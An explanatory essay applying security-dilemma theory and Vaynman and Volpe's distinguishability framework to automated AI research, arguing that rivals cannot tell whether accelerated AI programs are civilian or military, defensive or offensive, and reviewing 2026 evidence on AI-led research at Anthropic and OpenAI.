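# The Security Dilemma Between States That Cannot Tell Defensive from Offensive AI Programs

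## The security dilemma and the two conditions that govern it

The security dilemma is a situation in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so even states that want only security may end up competing. International relations scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to explain how governments with no great wish to fight could still arm against each other and go to war. It now applies to artificial intelligence (AI), especially between the United States and China. A country whose AI systems do much of its AI research can use the results to raise economic output, protect its networks and forces, or prepare an attack. A rival government that sees the research speed up may have no good way to tell which of these it faces. The danger of that uncertainty depends on conditions that theorists described long before anyone applied them to AI.

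### Anarchy and fear

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws between them; it does not imply disorder. Within a country, people can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbors. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid coasts, isolate colonies and stop other countries' trade, whatever the British government intended.

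John Herz had named the problem a generation earlier, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them must worry about attack. To escape the power of others they acquire more of their own, which makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst, starting a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same view by studying past wars in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950). People in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, but long afterwards the historian often finds that each side was half right and that a shared predicament had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield thought that an ordinary amount of greed and wilfulness was enough to produce such a conflict. He saw no prospect that leaders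 and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion, as *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts, whereas Herz thought that they could.

In Jervis's definition, the security dilemma arises because "many of the means by which a state tries to increase its security" lower the security of others. He used Rousseau's stag hunt to show how fear can do damage even without greed. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. For states, the best outcome is for all to disarm, the next best is to be armed while others are not, then for all to be armed, and the worst is to be disarmed among armed neighbors. States may fail to reach the best outcome even though they all prefer it.

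Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2, and restraint while the rival arms 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of arming is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60 percent sure its rival will hold back will therefore arm, and so will a rival that reasons the same way. If being caught disarmed were a catastrophe worth −6 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 89 percent sure before holding back.

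Jervis thought that this fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. States that are hard to destroy can wait to see what a rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent because it would have time to stop an aggressor whose intentions had become clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not afford to wait and interfered in its neighbors' politics to protect itself. States also face a difficulty over time that the hunters do not, because no government can bind its successors. Even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee that a peaceful rival would stay peaceful. Jervis still thought inspection valuable, since it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of coming danger.

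### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis had set out two accounts of what happens when a rival enlarges its forces in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and they imply opposite responses.

In the spiral model, a rival state builds up its military because it is afraid. Responding with a larger buildup confirms that fear and leads the rival to build up further, until the two countries are more hostile than their aims required. The sensible policy is therefore to hold back and reassure the rival. In the deterrence model, the rival builds up because it wants something and doubts that anyone will stop it. Restraint looks like weakness and invites further demands, so the sensible policy is to stand firm. MIT OpenCourseWare's *17.40F17 American Foreign Policy Lecture Slides* (2017) attribute war under both models to the same kind of mistake,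 in which a government wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply.

The choice between them depends on whether the rival is a security-seeking or a dominance-seeking state. A security-seeking state would stop competing if it could be sure the other side would stop too, while a dominance-seeking state would try to gain decisive power over others even if it were safe. The buildup may look the same in both cases.

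Governments have erred in both directions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Jervis used the exchange to show how a spiral starts. Leaders who assume the other side knows their aims are peaceful will treat its objections as proof of bad intent. In the 1930s the British made the opposite mistake. They believed the First World War had been avoidable, thought Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, and followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders. In Jervis's view, greater awareness of the security dilemma makes this second error more likely.

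The reasoning behind the spiral also has a gap. Jervis wrote that states often cannot read motives from military forces and therefore tend to assume the worst. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser (1997) objected that this does not follow, because an observer who has learned nothing new has no reason to change his estimate of the other state's motives. Glaser drew on work by Andrew Kydd for a better account. If the observer thinks the arming state may already have felt secure, the new weapons are some evidence of greed, and hostility can grow between two governments that reason without bias.

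The course notes for a second class at MIT OpenCourseWare accordingly reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception, as distinct from the tragic spirals that security competition itself produces. The distinction matters because trying to see one's own conduct through the rival's eyes may calm a quarrel that rests on misperception, but it will do less where both governments already reason well from poor evidence.

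Randall Schweller has argued that there is no security dilemma where a greedy state exists. Glaser disagrees because a state may be both greedy and insecure. Even if Schweller is right, his point is of little use to a government that does not yet know whether the state it faces is greedy.

### The offense-defense balance

Anarchy is constant, and yet some periods have been far more dangerous than others. Jervis put much of the difference down to two conditions.

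One condition is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack and gain or to defend and hold at equal cost. How much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack mostly affects arms races. Whether it is better to strike first or absorb the blow, given the forces both sides already have, mostly affects crises.

The following figures are only an illustration, but they follow Jervis's reasoning about why a defensive advantage lets an arms race settle down. If 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, a state can answer a rival's extra $100 million with $50 million. If the rival finds that reply threatening, it needs only $25 million to restore its position, and as the replies shrink, the combined extra spending levels off at $200 million. If it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, the replies are $120 million, $144 million,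 $173 million and so on, and they keep growing.

For timing, Jervis's main example is Europe in 1914. Bismarck's wars had been short, fairly cheap and decisive, and leaders expected the next one to be the same. They recruited allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets, and believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and each could have done so without giving the other a reason to strike. Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can evidently do as much harm as the balance itself.

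### Offense-defense differentiation

The other condition is offense-defense differentiation, which is whether the means of defense look different from the means of attack. Fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive means, because a fort cannot occupy anyone else's land. A less obvious example is Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbors, which complicated the supply of any army crossing the border, including Russia's own. Heavy mobile guns, by contrast, are especially good at destroying fortifications, and most delegations at the disarmament conferences between the world wars could at least agree that these guns were particularly valuable to a state planning an attack.

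Many weapons are neither clearly offensive nor clearly defensive. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive because they can be used only once the other side's planes arrive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the distinction hopeless and said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, replied that some cases were clear even if no fine line could be drawn. Jervis agreed with Simon but conceded that in many cases no judgment is possible.

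In the arithmetic above, the chain of replies continued only because each side's defense also threatened the other. If one side replies with forts, which do not threaten its rival, the rival has nothing to answer and the exchange ends after one step, even at $1.20 to the dollar. Jervis therefore held that a defensive advantage can only soften the security dilemma, while the ability to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones nearly abolishes it. With that ability, security-seeking states can recognize each other by what they buy, get warning when a neighbor starts to buy something else, and agree to ban weapons that serve mainly for attack.

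Arms purchases are still imperfect evidence of a state's intentions. A security-seeking state may want offensive arms because defense costs too much, because it expects to have to win back lost territory, or because it has promised to attack if its rival makes war on an ally. Aggressors also buy defenses. Hitler built a line of forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once it was complete and France could no longer enter Germany, the countries of Central Europe would begin to think differently about their foreign policies.

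### Jervis's four situations

Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security-seeking states behave like aggressors; arms races are likely and crises turn into wars. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. States can often find security policies that are compatible. |
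| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Security-seeking states can act differently from aggressors, and preparations for attack give warning. | Doubly stable. Security-seeking states have little reason to buy offensive forces, and aggressors reveal themselves by their posture. |

He placed Europe before 1914 close to the doubly dangerous case because of what its leaders believed. He thought the same countries would have been in the doubly stable case if they had understood their own technology better.

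He thought most of history fell under the milder dilemma, in which defense has the advantage but defensive and offensive postures look alike, because fortifications usually come with armies and mobile guns that can support an attack. Observers then learn little from the kind of weapons a state has and must judge mainly by the amount, which a frightened government interprets as a sign of hostile intent. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States held out for 60. The Japanese spokesman saw the ten-point difference as the margin that would make an American attack possible.

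Nuclear weapons supply an example for every cell of the table, and small technical changes move them from one cell to another. A land-based missile can serve either defense or offense, because it can destroy a city in retaliation or the other side's missiles in a first strike. Suppose each side has 100 such missiles, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one missile in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 missiles and faces the 50 that remain. Defense has the advantage, and neither side gains by going first. If each missile carries ten separately aimed warheads, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 on the other side. Each government then has a strong reason to fire first, even though the forces may look much as they did before.

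In the 1970s, when Jervis wrote, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not used to find and sink other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's. The threat came from anti-submarine equipment, which a state could visibly choose not to develop. As long as that equipment worked badly, the superpowers could approach the doubly stable case. If it ever worked well, attack would gain the advantage, though an observer could still see who was preparing to attack. Jervis admitted a complication, since navies also hunt submarines to protect ordinary shipping.

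### AI research as a case

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do a large part of the work, such as writing code, running experiments and proposing what to try next. The degree of automation varies, and by late 2026 it is no longer hypothetical. If it speeds up AI progress, the result is called AI research acceleration.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers produce one by training, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well across a wide range of tasks. Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run AI systems, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days of continuous use.

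Chris Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) was an early attempt to connect AI with the security dilemma. He pointed out that armed forces build AI into tanks, submarines, command centers and supply systems, so it is not a single weapon. Companies develop it largely for the market, which makes it a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. He expected rivals to be unsure how the other side would use AI and how powerful it would become.

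The purpose of an automated AI research program is harder to determine than the purpose of the weapons Jervis studied. An observer can rule out some uses of a fort because it cannot move, but no such physical limit confines a program whose product is better AI. Such a program would seem to belong in the upper row of the table, where a state's posture does not show its aims. The danger would then depend heavily on whether AI favors attack or defense.

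## Three distinctions a rival may be unable to draw

To work out what a rival's AI research program is for, a government has to answer three questions: whether the program is civilian or military, whether it is defensive or offensive, and whether the state behind it wants to keep up with others or dominate them. An observer may have a clear answer to one and no answer to the others, although people often treat them as a single question.

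Suppose a country's armed forces openly own a model that finds flaws in software. The model is plainly military, but it could be for defense or attack, because its owners can repair the flaws in their own networks or exploit them in someone else's. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) makes the same point about automated penetration testing, in which an AI system attacks a network to find its weak spots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), work on AI defenses may also speed up offensive capabilities. But the overlap has limits. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a better tool for finding flaws may help attackers while a different tool, for writing patches or detecting intruders, helps defenders.

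Suppose a system only writes patches and detects intruders, and it protects cloud servers where both banks and the armed forces rent space. An outsider can tell that the system is defensive, but not whether the program behind it is civilian or military.

A rival may also be unable to tell whether a state is catching up or trying to pull ahead. If a country buys AI-guided attack drones a year after its neighbor did, the purchase is military and offensive, but it is consistent with either aim. This distinction is sometimes easier to draw than the one between civilian and military programs. A country with a twentieth of the leader's compute cannot dominate anyone soon, even if nobody abroad knows whether its laboratories work for the army.

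Jervis's offense-defense differentiation covers only the distinction between defense and attack. A separate term, distinguishability, describes how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Jervis could mostly leave this aside because a fort is easy to tell from a business. With AI, it is the first distinction a rival has to draw, because companies do most of the research.

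### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states have limited some weapons and failed to limit others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observed that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value. They argued that agreement depends on how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones, and on how integrated the technology is. Integration means how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which affects how much an inspection would reveal.

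The idea of distinguishability goes back to Volpe's 2019 work on nuclear programs. Countries that want power stations and countries that want bombs use the same technology, and Volpe argued that the danger between them grows when outsiders cannot tell which is which. His test case was 3D printing. A factory full of general-purpose printers reveals less about its products than one with specialized molds and tools, so printing could help a country hide a weapons program. But printers also produce digital records, which a country that wanted only electricity could use to prove it. A new technology can therefore worsen or ease the security dilemma, depending on what it lets outsiders see.

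Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes. Physical characteristics are the most obvious. A battleship's guns and armor set it apart from a freighter, while some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. Development pathways diverge when the military version needs its own designs, tools or factories. Deployment patterns are where and how a state uses the finished technology. Conversion speed is how fast a state can turn a civilian asset into a military one, which determines how long outsiders have to notice.

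Inspectors are less likely to catch a fast changeover than a slow one. If they visit every three months, at least one visit must fall within a changeover that takes six months. If the changeover takes two days and the state times it without regard to the inspection schedule, the chance that a visit falls within it is about 2 percent. Inspectors may still see the result afterwards, but that helps only if the result looks military.

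Integration has two attributes: the range of a technology's uses and the cost of each additional unit. Cheap technologies with many uses spread widely, so an inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed drones may also learn about the power systems of commercial drones or weaknesses in other military ones. Vaynman and Volpe score integration in the armed forces and in the economy separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but it has few civilian uses beyond avalanche control.

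The two features combine into four situations:

| | Civilian and military uses easy to tell apart | Civilian and military uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few, specialized uses** | **Permissive zone.** States need little extra monitoring, and monitoring gives little away. | **Detection constraint.** States need close inspection but can usually afford to allow it. |
| **Many uses** | **Disclosure constraint.** Inspection would give much away, but states can often manage without it or restrict it. | **Dead zone.** States need close inspection and cannot afford to allow it. |

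### Twenty-four weapon technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested this scheme on 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with in the modern era. Five changed character over time, so the test covered 29 episodes. They judged that 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately and five counted neither way. They claim only that technology has its own effect on the outcome, alongside politics and the balance of power, not that it decides the outcome.

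Long-range rockets moved from the detection constraint to the permissive zone. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the effort failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviets had put missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Other scholars attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate that attributed it to the rockets and launch facilities themselves.

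Nuclear technology is the main example of the detection constraint. It scores badly on all four attributes of distinguishability, since a plant that enriches fuel for a power station can also enrich uranium for a bomb. States nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. These inspections exposed little about other military capabilities, since a visit to a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but the secrets they mentioned were nuclear.

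Sixteen of the 29 episodes, mostly involving conventional arms, fall under the disclosure constraint. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections because heavy guns and armor made a warship recognizable while it was still in the shipyard. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but limited when and where they could take place.

The dead zone contains five technologies: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no verification protocol. Five cases are a small basis for a general law, and motor vehicles add little, because the article's summary reports that governments considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space technology but mentions no such attempt for vehicles. The claim that the dead zone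 makes serious efforts at control fail therefore rests heavily on three technologies, and the article traces only space in detail.

### The anti-satellite talks

In the 1960s, American intelligence could generally tell what Soviet satellites were for, and a 1966 report concluded that a program to put bombs in orbit would be extremely difficult to hide. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban such weapons without including any way to verify compliance.

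Both features changed during the 1970s, moving space technology from the permissive zone to the dead zone. Spacecraft became able to maneuver and dock, and a craft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Satellites took on navigation, surveillance and targeting for ordinary military forces, and companies began to sell satellite services to shipping and other industries.

The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, fearing it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans regarded the shuttle as a civilian vehicle and refused, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that claim. The Americans, in turn, suspected that Soviet satellites carried hidden weapons. In 1984 the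 Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help in principle but would expose too much.

The timing makes it hard to blame the failure on the end of détente, the period of calmer relations between the superpowers, as some scholars do. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the two governments had signed SALT II, which limited missiles that each could recognize. In the late 1980s they worked out elaborate inspections for missiles but again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons.

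A government's statements about verification are also part of a political argument. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that opponents of a nuclear test ban used a real technical uncertainty to insist that any remaining possibility of cheating was disqualifying. The 1984 report to Congress could have served a similar purpose for officials who did not want a ban. The Carter administration did want one, so its statements are better evidence. In 1977, while still working out their position, its senior officials acknowledged that verification would be extremely difficult.

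### Scoring automated AI research

Vaynman and Volpe did not score automated AI research, but their six attributes are specific enough to apply to it.

| Attribute | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Low distinguishability | Data centers are large and visible, but the same chips can serve any purpose. |
| Development pathways | Low distinguishability | Civilian and military models can share most of their research and training. |
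| Deployment patterns | Low distinguishability at the research stage | Developers run the research systems in their own data centers whatever the goal. |
| Conversion speed | Low distinguishability | Operators can give chips and AI systems a new task without rebuilding anything. |
| Range of uses | High integration | The results can improve commercial products, intelligence work, logistics and weapons. |
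| Marginal cost | Mixed | A frontier program costs a great deal to build, but a further copy of its results costs little. |

Physical characteristics score low because observers can see a large computing cluster without being able to tell what it is for. A cluster is hard to hide, since it draws power and needs cooling and networking. But as Daley notes, the same cluster may serve research, products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Observers also cannot judge the quantity of AI as confidently as they could count cruisers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contrasts AI with planes and missiles, which are easy to count, and adds that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Past treaties relied on physical measurements that experts could check against an objective standard, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate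 Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no equivalent for AI.

From outside, a civilian uranium enrichment plant may look just like a military one. An inspector inside can tell them apart by measuring the product, because power stations use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI has no similar test and that its civilian and military research are completely inseparable. That is too strong for AI as a whole, since an observer who could examine a model trained only to pick out tanks on radar could easily tell that it was military. The claim is more plausible for research into general methods. If an automated program finds a cheaper way to train models, a bank and an air force can both use the discovery, and it has no measurable property, like enrichment level, that would show which use was intended.

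The same model can be deployed in different settings. In November 2024 the US company Anthropic announced that it had put its Claude model into a top-secret environment to help the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, evaluate risks. A foreign observer might take an interest in that setting but could not have predicted it from the research that produced the commercial model.

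The least certain score is for how much an inspection would reveal beyond the research itself. Frontier research sites do not appear to be isolated from other work. According to Daley, someone who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national security work. If the research stayed at a few expensive, isolated sites, it would be more like nuclear technology, and governments might tolerate inspections. On balance, automated AI research belongs in the dead zone of low distinguishability and high integration, though its low distinguishability is much better established.

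### An extrapolation from weapons

Vaynman and Volpe reached the same conclusion about AI as a whole, forecasting in 2023 that efforts to control it would face insurmountable challenges. Any sign of military use would probably lie deep in a system's code, and states would refuse to reveal that code because so many other capabilities would depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe suggested that regulating behavior might work better than regulating capabilities. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), they again placed AI in the dead zone. They applied their argument both to systems that already existed and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as highly autonomous AI that can match or surpass people at most economically valuable thinking work.

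Their forecast goes beyond their data. All 24 technologies they studied are weapons or weapon platforms (the vehicles and delivery systems that carry weapons to a target). They deliberately left out components, technologies that enable or improve weapons, support and logistics, and the means of production. That rule would have excluded AI, which they describe in their 2025 chapter as an enabling technology, like electricity. It would also have excluded automated AI research, which resembles a means of production because its product is better AI.

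Vaynman and Volpe's online appendix includes quick scores for a dozen excluded technologies. Semiconductors, high-performance computers, electricity and the internal combustion engine are all scored as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe know of no international agreement to limit any of these technologies, but they warn against counting them as nine or ten further successes for the theory. States had little to gain from mutual restraint in these technologies, and competition could leave both sides better off, so including them would probably overstate the effect of technology.

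That warning also applies to the AI forecast. If the United States and China never agree to limit AI research, it may be because they cannot verify a limit, or because at least one of them expects to gain more from going ahead. The 29 episodes do not show which explanation would be right for AI, which was never eligible for the data set.

The reasoning may still hold outside the data, and one episode in the appendix suggests that it does for the means of production. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany's manufacture of arms. Germany had to accept intrusive inspections because it had lost the war, but even inside the factories, Allied inspectors found it difficult to tell general machinery from machinery intended for war. Many of some 7,000 factories could make both civilian and military goods, and the firm Rheinmetall managed to produce artillery under cover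 of railway work. Inspectors with access to a data center might have a similar difficulty.

### Waiting until the purpose shows

A government might answer that it need not identify the purpose of research, because the purpose will show when someone fits a model to a weapon, tests it and deploys it. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* supports the premise, describing AGI as an information technology that would have a military effect only if its owner joined it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. The history of rockets also supports it. Although space launchers and missiles shared boosters, silos made the difference between them visible.

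Governments could make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose that armed forces run AI on isolated networks with distinct hardware, or build in technical markers that civilian systems lack. These measures would help an observer recognize finished military systems, but they would do much less to identify the purpose of the research that led to them.

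How much a rival can learn by waiting depends on the kind of weapon. A new submarine needs a hull, sea trials and a trained crew, and intelligence services know how to watch for these. A cyber attack may need none of them, because a model that breaks into networks can run in the data center where it was trained. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states may often trust their intelligence services to find the military sites that matter, but some dangerous military uses of AI may have no easily detectable site.

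AI may also remove some of the old signs that a system is military. Vaynman and Volpe imagine a cargo vessel with AI navigation that its owner refits with missile launchers and sends out without a crew, so it would not need the crew quarters that help identify a warship. They also expect that some civilian systems could be converted to military use in hours, when this once took months. That prediction is more believable for retraining a drone's software than for installing and testing missile launchers.

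Waiting can leave a state exposed even when the signs are clear. Suppose a state needs 18 months to turn a new model into a working weapon, and its rival needs 24 months from the first visible sign to prepare a defense. A rival that waits for the sign will be exposed for six months. If AI cuts the time needed to build the weapon to six months and the defense still takes 24, the exposure grows to 18 months. If the rival has equally good AI and cuts its own time by the same proportion, to eight months, the exposure shrinks to two.

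The value of waiting therefore depends on how large a lead the first state has. Vaynman and Volpe assume that major powers will reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, and that uncertainty about how long a lead will last will discourage dramatic moves. Under those assumptions, a government can wait a while. But learning a program's purpose after the weapon has begun to appear will do little to reassure a government that expects its rival to pull far ahead.

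Even when a weapon is visible, an observer can draw only some of these distinctions. When a navy fits a new AI model to its missile ships, an observer learns that the research has a military use and can judge whether the ships are better suited to attack or defense. The observer still does not know whether the state wants parity or dominance, or what else the research program is producing.

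## Why faster AI research serves every purpose at once

Faster AI research is hard to interpret because it improves many capabilities at once. This argument rests on three premises. AI research yields better general models or cheaper ways of making them. Companies, armed forces and intelligence services can apply those results to commerce, defense or attack with little extra work. Each gain also speeds up the next round of research. If these premises hold, a state can accelerate its research before deciding how to use the results, and a rival that notices may be trying to identify a purpose the state has not yet chosen.

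### What would make each premise false

The premise about general models fits the way developers now build AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, and notes that users often adapt them to particular fields. The premise would be false if faster research improved only a few skills. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "narrow" capability to improve AI algorithms from the "broad" capabilities that raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. Progress may be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and slow in messier work. Even a narrow acceleration would worry a rival, because breaking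 into networks and defending them are largely programming.

The premise that general AI capability converts easily to specific uses has some support. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new general-purpose models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is weak evidence of danger, but it does suggest that a company can come close to a weapons capability without aiming for one. The premise would be false if every use needed its own scarce data, long testing or a reorganized workforce. Business experience suggests that conversion takes some effort. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

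The premise about feedback would be false if new ideas became harder to find faster than AI systems added research effort. Other fields have long had this difficulty. Agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

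### Following one discovery to four users

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The budgets below are invented, but the uses are typical.

If the cost of training a model halves, a software firm that spends $10 million a year training its own coding assistant can save $5 million, or use it to train a second model that tests the assistant's code. A company that defends banks and ministries against intruders can retrain its detection model every three months instead of every six for the same money, so the model is less out of date when attackers change their methods. An intelligence service that could afford to train models to search intercepted messages in five languages can afford ten, or it can spend the saving on a model that looks for flaws in foreign networks.

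The laboratory itself will probably keep its budget and train its next model with the equivalent of twice the compute. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so one such discovery would cover more than a quarter of that gap.

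The firm also needs its own code to train on, the defender needs records of past intrusions, and the intelligence service needs cleared staff and isolated computers. But all three can use the same discovery, and the researchers who made it may have had none of these users in mind.

The benefits may be less equal than the example suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better methods raised the efficiency of pretraining, the long first phase of training, by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. A method that halves the laboratory's costs might therefore save the software firm much less. Such discoveries favor whoever has the most compute, namely the leading laboratories and any state that can draw on them.

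### How far AI had taken over AI research by late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At the next level down, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Together, the two levels covered more than 90 percent of the work, and Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

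Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the ratings. Even an accurate share would not measure speed. If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Depending on how Anthropic weights tasks, the share can also rise without Claude taking over any work from people. A team with 100 tasks, one of them led by Claude, would reach 26 percent if Claude also led 34 small new jobs that weren't worth the effort before AI.

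In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still have to set the priorities and define the tasks well. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's systems completed successfully.

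OpenAI had also disclosed in July that the share of its research compute used for running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable in research. But a share cannot exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less, and the 100-fold increase alone does not show how large it has become.

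Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. AI has gone further in engineering. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. For research, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one in which AI systems closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The AI systems used 800 hours in total, while two people working 40 hours each would have used 80. Another experiment tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

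Anthropic's staff have estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if the staff are right, AI progress would not speed up by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers the guess that people would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double.

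The newest figure comes from METR, an outside group that spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal records and staff. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The journalists Chan and Huamani reported several caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and may not hold for messier ones. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look larger. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but its view that AI itself was responsible was a best guess.

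Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that a full account of what drove the speedup could help others go faster too.

METR's estimate and Anthropic's own measure different things. METR compared this year with last year, while Anthropic compared its actual pace with the pace it would have had without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both estimates can be right if some of the speedup had a cause other than AI.

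### Whether the feedback sustains itself

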